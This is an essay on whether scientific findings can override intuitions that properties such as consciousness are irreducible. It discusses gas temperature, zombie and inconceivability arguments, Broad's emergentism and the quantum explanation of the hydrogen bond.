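# Whether lower-level facts can override the intuition that a higher-level property is irreducible

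## What does it mean to say that a property is reducible?

In philosophy, a property of a whole is reducible if its presence is nothing over and above the facts about the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* traces the phrase "over and above" to J.J.C. Smart, who argued in 1959 that mental states reduce to physical ones. Heat is the usual example of a reducible property. No single atom in a pan of hot soup is hot, but physicists can explain the soup's heat by how its molecules move.

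Being hot, being alive and being in pain are higher-level properties, which belong to wholes but not to their smallest parts. Lower-level facts are facts about the parts, their arrangement and the laws they obey. These are usually facts of physics, but a biologist who explains digestion by what cells do is also using lower-level facts.

Some higher-level properties, such as life and chemical behaviour, once seemed to many people to be more than any arrangement of parts, and consciousness and goodness still do. People reached these judgements by reflection, without experiments, and scientists have since explained some of the properties in lower-level terms. Philosophers therefore disagree about how much weight to give such a judgement against a scientific finding, or the prospect of one.

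Much of that disagreement concerns physicalism, the view that the physical facts determine all the facts, including mental and moral ones. Most people who defend reductions today are physicalists, but one can defend a reduction without being a physicalist. Bishop Berkeley, in the eighteenth century, reduced tables and chairs to collections of ideas and denied that matter exists. Many physicalists also deny that the mind reduces to the brain, at least in the strictest sense of "reduces".

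### Guarantee, identity and explanation

Someone who calls a property reducible may mean that the lower-level facts guarantee it, that it is identical to some lower-level property, or that we could in principle explain or deduce it from the lower-level facts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates the guarantee with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture printed in dots can be symmetrical or cluttered, and no two pictures differ in symmetry or clutter unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. Applied to the whole world, the claim is that nothing could match our world in every physical respect and differ in some other.

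This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If God always adjusted everyone's feelings to match their brain states, the two would be perfectly correlated, but feelings would still be something extra. Kistler uses this old possibility in *Can Reductive Explanations Be Constructed A Priori?* to argue that a perfect correlation does not explain why the correlation exists. Emergentists, who hold that some wholes have properties nobody could deduce from complete knowledge of the parts, can also accept a guarantee, because they think a law of nature ties the new property to the arrangement of the parts. A physicalist may answer that she wants a stronger guarantee, one that would hold whatever God or the laws of nature had been like. Even this may not be enough. The set whose only member is Socrates exists in every possible situation in which Socrates exists, but a set is a very different kind of thing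 from a person. Most philosophers conclude that reduction needs the guarantee and something more.

Identity would meet this further requirement. If pain just is the firing of certain nerve fibres, there is no separate property for a law or a God to attach to the firing. But humans and octopuses may both feel pain despite having very different nervous systems, in which case pain in general is not one kind of nerve firing. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Lewis and, after him, Jaegwon Kim replied by making the identities local, so that human pain is one neural property, lizard pain another and octopus pain a third. This reply is harder to extend to social properties. The United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit has legal power over lower courts, and no property known to physics seems a plausible candidate for that power. Few people would take this as a refutation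 of physicalism, so requiring identity in every case seems too strict.

The remaining claim is that we can explain why the higher-level property is present by appeal to the lower-level facts. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) requires only that we can explain the high-level phenomenon wholly in terms of low-level ones. This is possible even when the property is multiply realizable. Digestion could work in many different ways, but a physiologist can still explain how a particular gut digests. A more demanding version requires a priori entailment, which means that someone could know "if these lower-level facts hold, then so does this higher-level one" by understanding and reasoning alone. Chalmers and Frank Jackson hold that a successful reduction must meet this standard, and Kistler disagrees.

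According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry*, philosophers of chemistry similarly distinguish the claim that more basic properties determine chemical ones from the claim that chemists could derive the laws of chemistry from those of physics. The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists already had all the laws that chemistry needs, but that applying them exactly gives equations "much too complicated to be soluble". If he was right, a reasoner with no limit on calculation could still do the derivations that are too complicated for chemists. Philosophers normally have such a reasoner in mind when they ask whether a property is deducible, so a failure to derive a property only because the calculations are too long would not be evidence about whether the property is something extra.

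### The temperature of a gas

If the helium in a rigid box is an ideal gas, it has very many atoms, which are tiny compared with the gaps between them. The atoms move at random in all directions, don't attract one another, and bounce off the walls and each other without losing energy. OpenStax's *Pressure, Temperature, and RMS Speed* derives the behaviour of such a gas from Newton's laws.

Follow one atom of mass m that moves towards a wall at speed v_x. It bounces straight back, so its momentum changes by 2mv_x. If the box has length l, the atom returns to that wall after a time 2l/v_x. Its average push on the wall is the momentum change divided by the time, or mv_x²/l. Now add up all N atoms. Because they move equally in all three directions, the average of v_x² is a third of the average of v², the square of the full speed. Dividing the total force by the area of the wall gives the pressure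 p in a box of volume V:

pV = (1/3) N m × (average of v²)

Everything so far is mechanics, and temperature has not yet come in. It comes in through the ideal gas law, pV = NkT, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives the mean kinetic energy of an atom:

(1/2) m × (average of v²) = (3/2) kT

In helium at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the average kinetic energy is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per atom. A helium atom has a mass of 6.65 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, so its typical speed (the square root of the average squared speed) is about 1,370 metres a second.

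The behaviour of the gas follows from these figures. If a 25-litre box holds 6.02 × 10²³ such atoms, the pressure formula gives about 100,000 pascals, roughly atmospheric pressure. Heating the sealed box to 600 K doubles the mean energy and therefore the pressure. Heat flow follows too. Atoms of a hot gas pass on energy of motion when they collide with atoms of a cold one, and Nave, in *Kinetic Temperature*, identifies this transfer as what carries energy from hot regions to cold. The net flow stops when the mean kinetic energies are equal. The mean energy, (3/2)kT, does not depend on the mass of the atom, so xenon at 300 K has the same mean energy as helium at 300 K, although its much heavier atoms move at only about 240 metres a second. If the two are mixed, no net heat passes between them, as we expect of two gases at the same temperature.

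The example nearly satisfies all three claims. The motions of the atoms fix the temperature of the gas, and the derivation shows why a hotter gas pushes harder on its box. Treating temperature as mean kinetic energy is mostly harmless for an ideal gas, but the identity does not hold in general. A hot oven with the air pumped out still contains radiation, which has a temperature but no atoms. The conduction electrons in a piece of copper at room temperature have a mean kinetic energy about a hundred times (3/2)kT. Temperature is therefore rather like pain in humans and octopuses, in that different lower-level facts underlie it in different systems.

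The equation can also be read in either direction, but reduction is supposed to run one way. Kuipers (2022), in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, raises this as a problem for the standard account, because the link between temperature and mean kinetic energy would let us "reduce" the motion of the atoms to the temperature just as easily. The priority of the atoms has to come from something else, most naturally the fact that the gas consists of them.

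The gas law and the evidence for atoms came from measurement, so nobody could have worked all this out by thinking about the word "temperature".

### The intuition and what can defeat it

Few people who follow the derivation of gas pressure feel that it leaves something out. But many people find that they could accept a complete account of what every nerve cell does when a man burns his hand and still not see why the burn hurts, and that more facts of the same sort wouldn't help. This is an intuition of irreducibility, a judgement made on reflection and without experiment that no lower-level facts could add up to a given property. Some philosophers make the intuition more precise by describing a zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no conscious experience.

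Philosophers call such a judgement a priori because its support comes from understanding and reasoning alone. Anyone who understands the words can see that all vixens are female, but we would have to observe foxes to find out whether all vixens are cunning. We may still need experience to acquire the concepts, and a person who had never felt pain might have no view about whether it reduces. But that experience is not evidence for the judgement.

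The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* describes a leading account, due to George Bealer, on which such an intuition is an intellectual seeming. On reflection, something strikes us as necessarily so, or as possible. Bealer contrasts this with the expectation that a house will fall if someone digs away its foundations, which rests on an understanding of how the physical world works. The intuition about pain fits his description because it is about what lower-level facts *could* do. Something can also still seem true after we stop believing it. In the Müller-Lyer drawing, two equal lines with differently turned arrowheads look unequal even to people who have measured them. So the fact that an intuition persists, even in people who know the science, is poor evidence that it is true.

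The a priori standing of a judgement does not protect it from experiment. Even if a person's evidence for a belief includes no experiences, experiences can still count against it, because how well supported a belief is depends on all her evidence, and she can always get more. Some philosophers have thought otherwise. Kant described a priori knowledge as absolutely independent of all experience, and Philip Kitcher has argued that anyone with a priori justification in the full sense could ignore whatever observation revealed about the kind of world she lives in. Kant's own view that every event has a cause may be a counterexample. He thought it a priori, but many physicists now hold, reasonably, that some subatomic events are random. Their view depends on one reading of quantum mechanics, but nobody thinks Kant's careful reflection bars them from holding it.

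Such evidence can defeat a belief by giving reason to think that the belief is false or that its source is unreliable. In John Hawthorne's example of the second kind, a person works carefully through a mathematical proof and then receives good evidence that he is mad. The theorem may well be true, but he is no longer entitled to rely on his proof.

Epistemologists often reserve "override" for evidence that a belief is false. In the wider sense that matters for reduction, a scientific finding might override an intuition of irreducibility in three ways.

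Lower-level facts might show that the intuition is false. If someone had judged that no motion of particles could amount to the pressure of a gas, the derivation above would have refuted them. What counts as a refutation depends on what the intuition denies. Proof that brain states guarantee pain would refute someone who thought those states could occur without pain, but not someone who thought we could never explain pain in terms of brain states.

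A lower-level fact might show that people would have the intuition whether or not it is true. Suppose psychologists found that the way people think about their own states would lead them to judge pain irreducible whether or not it is. The judgement would then be no guide to the nature of pain. Like Hawthorne's madman, we would have lost our reason for the belief without gaining a reason to think it false, and pain might still be irreducible.

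Learning the lower-level facts might instead lead us to revise the concept that the intuition was about. Chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release, for the oxygen theory of combustion. Similarly, the concept of mental illness replaced that of demonic possession. An earlier thinker might have judged that no facts about the body could add up to possession, and in a sense she would have been right, since no brain disorder amounts to a demon. But her intuition no longer matters, because no one was ever possessed.

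Philosophers of science such as Clifford Hooker and John Bickle place reductions on a scale according to how much they revise the old concept, from smooth ones that keep it almost intact to bumpy ones that discard it. The hard cases lie in between. Chalmers opens his paper by saying that we must revise our conception of either consciousness or nature to find a place for consciousness in nature. A revised concept of consciousness might cover only what a brain does, such as telling stimuli apart, reporting on its own states and controlling behaviour. Consciousness would then no longer seem irreducible. Anyone who still had the intuition would reply that the subject had changed, and it would take a further argument to show that the new concept was a better account of the old subject.

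It remains to ask whether lower-level findings can do any of these things to the intuitions about consciousness and goodness, and whether findings that nobody has made yet also matter. An intuition of irreducibility is a judgement about every possible lower-level fact, including facts unknown to the person who makes it. A chemist in 1800 who judged that no facts about particles could account for the behaviour of water was making a judgement about electrons too, though she had never heard of them. Her ignorance may already have weakened that judgement, a century before anyone discovered the electron, and the same may be true of judgements about consciousness today.

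## How can reflection alone seem to show that a property is irreducible?

Like the chemist of 1800, people who judge today that consciousness is irreducible may be wrong because of facts they don't know. The conceivability argument is meant to avoid this risk by considering all the physical facts together, including undiscovered ones.

Descartes gave an early version. In the sixth of his *Meditations* he reasoned that he could clearly understand his mind without his body, that God could create whatever he clearly understood, and that mind and body must therefore be distinct things. The modern version does without God. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, lets P stand for the complete truth about the physical world, down to the smallest particle, and Q for some truth about conscious experience, such as the truth that someone is in pain. The argument has three premises:

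1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.

Anyone who accepts all three has to conclude that physicalism is false. A world of zombies is the usual example of P without Q.

Few philosophers dispute the third premise, because physicalists hold that the physical facts fix all the others. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, illustrated the point with a story about creation. If a world could match ours physically but differ in what its inhabitants feel, then God still had work to do after settling the physical facts. "Possible" has a broad sense here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people, if any, think that zombies actually exist, and the laws of nature may well forbid them. The question is whether a world could have had the same physics as ours with nothing tying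 experience to brains.

The argument needs a repair because physicalists, who are only making a claim about our world, can admit that some other world has all our physical facts and a few ghosts as well. Defenders can add a clause to P saying that the world contains nothing beyond what must exist given the physical facts. They also don't need a zombie. It is enough if a physical duplicate of you could, for a moment, see a slightly different shade in a corner of the visual field. Some critics find it absurd that a zombie would sincerely insist that it was conscious, but that objection does not apply to this duplicate.

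P already contains every physical fact. If neuroscientists discover a process in brain cells that accompanies every experience, that process was in P all along, and anyone who conceived of P without Q had already allowed for it. Defenders therefore hold that no particular discovery can undermine the argument. But anyone who accepts the first premise claims to know that Q does not follow from a list of facts she has never seen in full. A discovery would add nothing to P, but it might show her that she had misjudged what P implies.

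Chalmers answers that she needs only a general idea of what sort of facts are on the list. Physics describes how things are arranged, how they change and how they interact, and he holds that nothing about how an experience feels follows from facts of that sort. People who hold the ignorance view, that consciousness seems irreducible only because we lack relevant lower-level knowledge, doubt that anyone can yet know that nothing follows.

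### Apparent and ideal conceivability

In 1769 Leonhard Euler proposed a conjecture which implies that the sum of four fifth powers of positive whole numbers is never a fifth power. Nobody found a counterexample until 1966, when L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin searched by computer and found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

A mathematician in 1900 could have conceived that Euler's conjecture was true, in the sense that she saw no contradiction in it. But there was a contradiction, and she could have checked it with pencil and paper if she had hit on the right five numbers. Since the truths of arithmetic could not have been otherwise, she was conceiving of something impossible. The conjecture was apparently conceivable, meaning that nobody had noticed a contradiction in it, but not ideally conceivable, because unlimited reasoning would have found one.

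Chalmers makes the same point with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Both the conjecture and its denial look consistent to someone with no proof either way, although one of them must be impossible. He concludes that only ideal conceivability is a reliable guide to possibility. This restriction protects the second premise from mathematical counterexamples but makes the first harder to defend, because the defender must now claim that even unlimited reasoning would reveal no contradiction in P without Q.

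We can sometimes know what an ideal reasoner would find, though some critics deny this. As Chalmers points out, we know that no amount of reasoning would make it coherent that 0 = 1, and that none would rule out the existence of at least one person. But we can grasp each of these claims at once, whereas P is far longer than any proof anyone has ever written. Someone who looks for a contradiction in something that long and finds none has learned very little. The first premise therefore depends on the general claim that facts about arrangement and change never imply facts about feeling.

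Its defenders also appeal to imagination. Nobody can check infinitely many sums in her head and see that none is a fifth power, so the mathematician of 1900 had only failed to refute Euler. A person who conceives of a flying pig does more, because she imagines a situation in which a pig flies and can keep adding details without trouble. Chalmers calls this positive conceivability. He thinks zombies are positively conceivable too, and that it is hard to find anything that seems positively conceivable but turns out to contain a contradiction.

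Others doubt that anyone can positively imagine a zombie, because a picture of a working human body fits a conscious person equally well. Chalmers replies that imagining a situation without consciousness is no harder than imagining a world without angels. We can imagine absences, as he says, but here we would also have to fill in all the physical facts in P. People actually imagine a human body and stipulate that it feels nothing.

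Some physicalists reject the first premise. They think that calling someone conscious means only that she has states that guide what she thinks and does in certain ways. A zombie has states that do all of this, so it would be conscious by definition, and the idea of a zombie would be incoherent. This is a minority position even among physicalists, because most people think that "in pain" describes how a state feels as well as what it does.

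### Water without H2O

In the middle of the twentieth century, some philosophers proposed that pain is identical to the stimulation of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), they found this no more puzzling conceptually than the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge or that water is H2O. They took all these identities to be contingent, meaning true but possibly false had things been different. Kripke argued that they were wrong about both water and pain.

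"Water" is our name for the particular stuff in our rivers and taps, which is H2O. Suppose the rivers had instead held a clear, drinkable liquid with a different make-up, which philosophers call XYZ. On Kripke's view, the rivers would then have contained no water, only something that looked and tasted like it. So water could not have been anything but H2O. Yet nobody could have learned this by reflection. Chemists had to do experiments, and someone who supposes that they made a mistake does not contradict herself.

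"Water is not H2O" is therefore conceivable, even for an ideal reasoner, but impossible. It looks like a clear counterexample to the second premise, and a physicalist can suggest that "P is true and Q is false" is another. In that case, the link between brains and experience would be necessary, even though nobody could work it out by reflection alone.

Chalmers replies by asking what a person has in mind when she conceives that water is not H2O. She might imagine a world whose rivers and oceans are full of XYZ, and that world is possible. The problem arises only when she describes it. Chalmers distinguishes two ways of thinking about such a world.

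She can consider the XYZ world as actual. She then supposes that the chemists were wrong and that XYZ has always come out of her taps. If she learned this, she ought to conclude that water is not H2O. Alternatively, she can consider the XYZ world as counterfactual. She then takes it as settled that her own taps run with H2O, and asks what would have been true if the oceans had been full of XYZ. They would not have contained water. So the sentence "water is not H2O" is true of the XYZ world considered as actual and false of the same world considered as counterfactual. Chalmers calls his version of the argument two-dimensional because it evaluates sentences in both ways.

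The other standard examples work in the same way. The morning star and the evening star are both Venus and could not have been two different things, but we can imagine a sky in which one planet appears at dawn and another at dusk. If that turned out to be our sky, we would say that the morning star is not the evening star. In each case, the person who seems to conceive of something impossible is thinking of a real possibility and describing it wrongly. To fit these cases, Chalmers proposes the general principle that if a statement is ideally conceivable, then some possible world makes it true when we consider that world as actual.

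Applied to consciousness, the principle implies that if "P is true and Q is false" is ideally conceivable, some possible world W makes it true when considered as actual. Physicalism is a claim about how things could have been, so refuting it requires that W also make the statement true when considered as counterfactual. This step failed in the case of water, and the physicalist needs it to fail here too, either because of Q or because of P.

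The first case is Q, taken here as the truth that someone is in pain. The physicalist would have to say that the people in W are in pain, because they have the brain state that is identical to pain, and that they lack only the feeling by which we recognise it. Heat works this way, since a fire would still be hot if nobody felt heat. But a pain that does not hurt is not a pain, and anything that feels like pain is one. Kripke had already used this difference against the identity theorists. We recognise water by its look and taste, which another liquid could share, but anything that shared the feeling by which we recognise pain would be pain. So if nobody in W feels pain, nobody in W is in pain, however we consider W.

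That leaves P. Physicists identify mass by its effects, since things with mass resist acceleration and attract one another. Perhaps "mass" names whatever property has these effects in our world, much as "water" names the stuff in our rivers. In W, a different property might have the same effects. W would then match our world in everything physicists can measure but differ in its underlying properties, so it would not be a true physical duplicate, and its lack of experience would not threaten physicalism.

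A physicalist who replies this way has to say that experience depends on the underlying nature of mass and charge, which goes beyond anything physics describes. Chalmers calls this view Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell, and thinks it may be true. He therefore concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true. He allows that Russellian monism might count as a kind of physicalism, but many physicalists would not want it, since it makes consciousness depend on something no experiment reveals.

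The argument now depends on the general principle, which Chalmers defends mainly by arguing that it has no clear counterexamples. Identity physicalists, who think that consciousness is physical although nobody could deduce it from P, have to say that consciousness is an exception. Chalmers thinks that saving physicalism is a poor reason to make an exception to a principle that works everywhere else.

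There may be exceptions elsewhere, however. *The Inconceivability Argument* (Cutter 2023) discusses some that the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has pressed. On the usual view, Socrates could not exist without the set whose only member is Socrates. But one can coherently suppose that Socrates exists and there are no sets at all. This does not rest on a mistake like the one about water, because "set" does not name some stuff that we recognise by its look. Similarly, many hold that particles arranged as a chair must make up a further object, though one can conceive of the particles without the object. Philosophers who deny that there are sets or chairs usually think such things could not have existed, and on that view their existence is conceivable but impossible.

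Chalmers has a fallback reply to a related example, a God who exists necessarily although no reasoning could prove it. The physical facts would then guarantee that God exists, but God would still not be physical, so such necessities would not help the physicalist. Chalmers could say the same of sets. A physicalist may reply that a chair is hardly something extra in the way God would be, and that consciousness could be like the chair. I think the cases of sets and chairs weaken the principle.

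### The mirror argument

The same principle also seems to support physicalism. Imagine a world with all our physical facts and nothing else, whose inhabitants feel exactly what we feel. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, calls these inhabitants anti-zombies. If physicalists are right, we are anti-zombies.

The idea of an anti-zombie contains no obvious contradiction. If whatever is conceivable is possible, then anti-zombies are possible. Their world contains only the physical facts, so those facts must be sufficient for experience. Our world has the same physical facts, so they must be sufficient for experience here too, and physicalism is true.

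This conclusion contradicts the zombie argument's. There is only one way for a world to have all our physical facts and nothing else, and its inhabitants are either conscious or not. So zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be possible. Either the principle is false, or one of the two ideas contains a contradiction that people have missed. Frankish regards the result as a stand-off and thinks the natural response is to give up the principle.

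Campbell, Copeland and Deng call this kind of reply a mirror argument in *The Inconceivable Popularity of Conceivability Arguments*, and they apply it well beyond zombies. For example, one modern argument for God's existence starts from the premise that a God who exists necessarily is conceivable and therefore possible. If such a being is possible, it exists in every possible world, including ours. But it is also conceivable, and so by the same reasoning possible, that there is no God. If that is possible, no God exists necessarily.

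The dualist, who holds that consciousness is non-physical, can reply in two ways, both of which Chalmers uses against Peter Marton and Scott Sturgeon's earlier version of the argument. Their version begins with the premise that it is conceivable that P *necessitates* Q. Chalmers objects that this is a claim about every possible world, and that such claims are much harder to conceive clearly than claims about a single world. The objection has some force, but it does not apply to anti-zombies, since anyone who imagines them imagines only one world.

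His other answer is that physicalism about consciousness is at most apparently conceivable. We have not found a contradiction in it, but many people find it very hard to imagine that an experience is a physical process. If zombies are ideally conceivable and the principle holds, then the idea of an anti-zombie must contain a contradiction. Frankish replies that a physicalist can reverse this reasoning and infer from the conceivability of anti-zombies that the idea of a zombie contains a hidden contradiction. He also denies that the difficulty of imagining physicalism matters. It is harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same man than that they were two men, but neither idea contradicts itself. The special way we think about our own experiences might also make it seem that they could not be physical even if they are.

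Campbell and colleagues argue that the dualist faces a dilemma. If she has no reason to think that anti-zombies are inconceivable, then her own principle proves physicalism. If she does have a reason, then that reason refutes physicalism without the zombie argument. They compare her to a burglar who finds a window latched, breaks down the door to unlatch it from inside, then goes back out and climbs in through the window. They add that uncertainty does not help her. If she is 70% confident that anti-zombies are inconceivable, she should be 70% confident that her argument is redundant and 30% confident that it leads to absurdity.

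The point about uncertainty is too hasty. The idea of an anti-zombie might contain a contradiction that nobody has found, and nobody could use that contradiction in a proof until it was found. If the dualist had strong grounds for thinking that zombies are ideally conceivable, and only weak grounds for thinking the same of anti-zombies, she could reasonably conclude that anti-zombies are not ideally conceivable. Her argument would not be redundant, because she would have learned something from it.

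But she does need the grounds to be unequal. So far neither side has found a contradiction in the other's idea, and both ideas have the same number of unexamined physical details. She can point to a difference in how the two cases strike her. She finds it easy to imagine the physical facts without the experience. She can also imagine the two side by side, but she cannot see how the physical facts could amount to the experience. If she relies on this difference, she is already appealing to an intuition of irreducibility, and the zombies add little. VandenHombergh, in *Inconceivable physicalism*, also turns the two-dimensional argument against its defenders, who end up committed to the inconceivability of the view they oppose.

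### Cutter's inconceivability argument

Cutter accepts that commitment and starts from it. He rejects physicalism but has never found the zombie argument entirely convincing. He argues instead that we cannot conceive, even in principle, of Q holding wholly in virtue of physical facts. For example, we cannot conceive of someone having a vivid experience of pink wholly in virtue of the movements of colourless atoms that feel nothing. He holds that if something is inconceivable in principle, we have good reason to think it false. He concludes that we do not have experiences wholly in virtue of physical facts, so physicalism is false.

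"Wholly in virtue of" refers to what something consists in, not what causes it. A match may cause a fire, but a party takes place in virtue of teenagers drinking, dancing and listening to music. We can conceive of a traffic jam that exists wholly in virtue of cars slowing down behind an accident. We can also conceive of a bearded man causing a traffic jam by saying "abra kadabra", but not of a traffic jam that exists wholly in virtue of his saying it, with no cars involved. Nor can we conceive of a lump of matter being bright pink wholly in virtue of being spherical. Cutter thinks it equally inconceivable for a lump to have an *experience* of bright pink wholly in virtue of being spherical.

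He works up from the lump to the brain. He first replaces the sphere with an arbitrary arrangement in space, and it still seems inconceivable that the experience should consist in the arrangement. He then lets the arrangement change over time, lets its earlier states cause its later ones, and assigns each part a place in some mathematical structure, but argues that none of these additions helps. Since he takes physics to deal only in facts of these kinds, he concludes that the experience cannot consist in physical facts. Like Chalmers's argument, this does not rule out Russellian monism, because that view appeals to something beneath the facts that physics describes.

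Cutter uses two principles to argue that a claim is false because it is inconceivable. The first is that every physical truth is conceivable, at least by an unlimited mind. The second is that if B holds wholly in virtue of A, and we can conceive of A and B, then it is also conceivable that B holds wholly in virtue of A. He knows of no plausible exception outside the dispute about consciousness, so he thinks a physicalist who makes an exception there is guilty of special pleading.

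The examples of sets and chairs do not affect these principles, because they suggest that some conceivable things are impossible, whereas a critic of Cutter needs something true but inconceivable. We can easily conceive that the set of Socrates exists in virtue of Socrates, or that a chair exists in virtue of its particles.

Cutter also argues that anyone who accepts the zombie argument must accept his first premise. Suppose it were conceivable that Q holds wholly in virtue of P. It would then be possible, by the same principle used to infer that zombies are possible. But if Q holds wholly in virtue of P, then P guarantees Q, and on the standard logic of possibility, a guarantee of this kind that holds in one possible world holds in all of them. Zombies would therefore be impossible. So anyone who thinks zombies are possible must deny that it is conceivable for Q to hold wholly in virtue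 of P. This uses the mirror argument's reasoning against physicalism. The charge of redundancy does not apply to Cutter, because his own argument does not use zombies.

His argument is also much closer to what puzzles people about the burned hand. Someone can fail to see why the burn hurts without ever having imagined a person whose burns don't hurt. She may even think such a person is impossible, because God or some unbreakable law always joins the pain to the nerve activity. Cutter's first premise is her intuition of irreducibility, stated more carefully and applied to facts about structure and change.

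This closeness is also a weakness. People who distrust the intuition will distrust the premise, and the steps from the lump to the brain may not persuade them. Nobody expects a sphere to feel anything, or movement alone to make the difference. Physicalists expect a very particular organisation of billions of cells to make the difference, and we have no clear idea what it would be like to conceive of that organisation in full. Cutter thinks an unlimited mind would do no better, because our trouble with the pink lump has nothing to do with complexity. But he concedes that his reasoning falls well short of proof, and that there may be facts about the structure of brain activity, which nobody has yet imagined, that could not coherently hold without consciousness.

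An identity physicalist can object to the second premise instead. Suppose that pain is a certain brain state. We can conceive of that state holding wholly in virtue of the movements of particles when we think of it as a brain state, but not when we think of it as pain. On this view, we fail because we have two unconnected ways of thinking about one thing, so our failure is no guide to whether the thing is physical. Cutter replies that there is presumably also some psychological explanation of why we cannot conceive of an object that is longer than itself, and nobody takes that as a reason to think such an object might exist. This shows that explaining why we find something inconceivable does not by itself discredit the judgement. The physicalist would have to show that we would find a physical basis for pain inconceivable even if pain had one. The same is not true of our reasons for rejecting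 an object longer than itself.

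## Have discoveries overturned such judgements before?

Physicalists often answer arguments like Cutter's by appealing to history. Thoughtful people once judged that no arrangement of lifeless particles could explain how compounds form, how animals reproduce or how people hold a conversation, and later discoveries proved many of them wrong. The judgement about pain may also be wrong, but the strength of this comparison depends on how similar the judgements are. Chemistry is the best case to check, because a philosopher published a careful account of it only two years before physicists explained the chemical bond.

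### Broad's archangel

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) asked whether chemical and living behaviour are ultimately different from the behaviour of bodies that merely push one another about. He knew some chemistry, having worked in a chemical laboratory for the British Ministry of Munitions during the First World War (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charlie Dunbar Broad*).

Broad used a clock as his example of a whole with nothing mysterious about it. A man who had never seen one could predict what it would do if he knew how the parts fitted together and had learnt the mechanics of springs and wheels from other things. Broad called explanations like this mechanistic. On the rival view, emergence, even complete knowledge of how the parts behave alone or in other combinations would not be enough to predict how the whole behaves.

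Silver chloride seemed to fit the emergent view. Whenever silver and chlorine combine in the right way, the compound has the same properties, but as far as Broad could tell, the only way to discover those properties was to study silver chloride itself. He also thought that nothing chemists knew about oxygen from studying it without hydrogen gave any reason to expect the two to combine at all.

Broad accepted that pure thought cannot predict the clock either. If one tap delivers ten litres a minute and another delivers five, the two together may not deliver fifteen, since they may share a pipe. We have to learn from experience how separate effects combine, but once we have learnt a rule of combination from many systems, we can apply it to a new one. In 1925 physicists had such a rule for forces, but chemists had none for compounds.

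To set aside human limits, Broad imagined "a mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. He made two claims about this archangel that readers sometimes confuse. One was that if chemical behaviour is emergent, the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without having observed samples. This only states what emergence would mean. Broad thought chemistry offered the most plausible example of emergence, but he did not think a mechanistic chemistry was impossible a priori. He also allowed that apparent emergence in the physical world might always be due to our ignorance of microscopic structure or our weak mathematics.

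Broad's claim about smell was unconditional. Nitrogen and hydrogen combine to form ammonia, which has three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom, dissolves readily in water and has a pungent smell. Broad argued that if, for the sake of argument, chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could deduce all of these facts except the smell. He could predict changes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves, but he could not know that a smell would accompany them unless he had smelled ammonia or someone had told him.

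Broad based his opinion about chemistry on the evidence available in 1925, and he expected more evidence to bear on it. His claim about smell is an intuition of irreducibility in the full sense, because he reached it by reflection and thought it would hold whatever anyone discovered about atoms.

### The hydrogen molecule

Two neutral hydrogen atoms bind strongly, but in 1925 nobody knew what force could hold them together, since each contains as much positive charge as negative. The chemist Gilbert Lewis had proposed in 1916 that a bond is a pair of electrons shared by two atoms. He speculated that the ordinary law of electric force might fail at very short distances.

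In 1927, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London explained, without introducing a new force, how two hydrogen atoms bond. *The Genesis of the Quantum Theory of the Chemical Bond* (Esposito and Naddeo, 2013) follows their calculation step by step. Heitler and London started from the equation Erwin Schrödinger had published the year before, which determines the energies available to any collection of charged particles. The forces in it are the familiar electrical ones. The two electrons repel each other, as do the two nuclei, and each nucleus attracts both electrons.

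Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wave function, a quantity spread through space whose square gives the probability of finding the electron at each place. Physicists already knew the wave function of the electron in a single hydrogen atom. When two hydrogen atoms are close together, electron 1 may be near nucleus A and electron 2 near nucleus B, or the other way round. These two arrangements have the same energy, and no experiment can tell the electrons apart, so Heitler and London combined the arrangements, which can be done in two ways.

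If we add the two possibilities, the electrons are more likely to be found between the nuclei, where both nuclei attract them. If we subtract one from the other, the electrons tend to avoid that region. Compared with two separate atoms, the energies are:

added: (C + X) / (1 + S)

subtracted: (C − X) / (1 − S)

Here C is the ordinary electrical energy between the two atoms, treated as nuclei surrounded by clouds of charge. S measures how much the two atomic wave functions overlap. X, the exchange term, arises because each electron can be near either nucleus, and has no counterpart in classical physics.

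When the nuclei are 0.85 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), C is about −0.42 electronvolts (eV), X is about −4.26 eV and S is about 0.486. The added combination has an energy of −4.68/1.486, or about −3.15 eV, so the atoms bind. The subtracted combination has an energy of about +7.5 eV, so the atoms repel each other. C alone does not fall much below −0.5 eV at any distance, so a physicist with only classical forces and these charge clouds would have predicted a weak bond.

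Heitler and London could only set a limit on one of the integrals in X, but Yoshikatsu Sugiura worked it out exactly some months later. The method gives a binding energy of 3.2 eV, about two thirds of the measured 4.74 eV, according to *Molecular Chemistry for Dark Matter* (2021).

There was already a good reason to expect a shortfall, though an emergentist might have claimed that the missing third of the bond's strength was irreducible. Heitler and London assumed that each electron keeps the wave function it has in a separate atom and that the two electrons are never both near the same nucleus. In quantum mechanics, an approximate wave function can never give an energy below the true minimum, so a crude one will underestimate the strength of the bond. Better wave functions should therefore close the gap, and in 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge did so, obtaining about 4.7 eV with a wave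 function that depended on the distance between the electrons.

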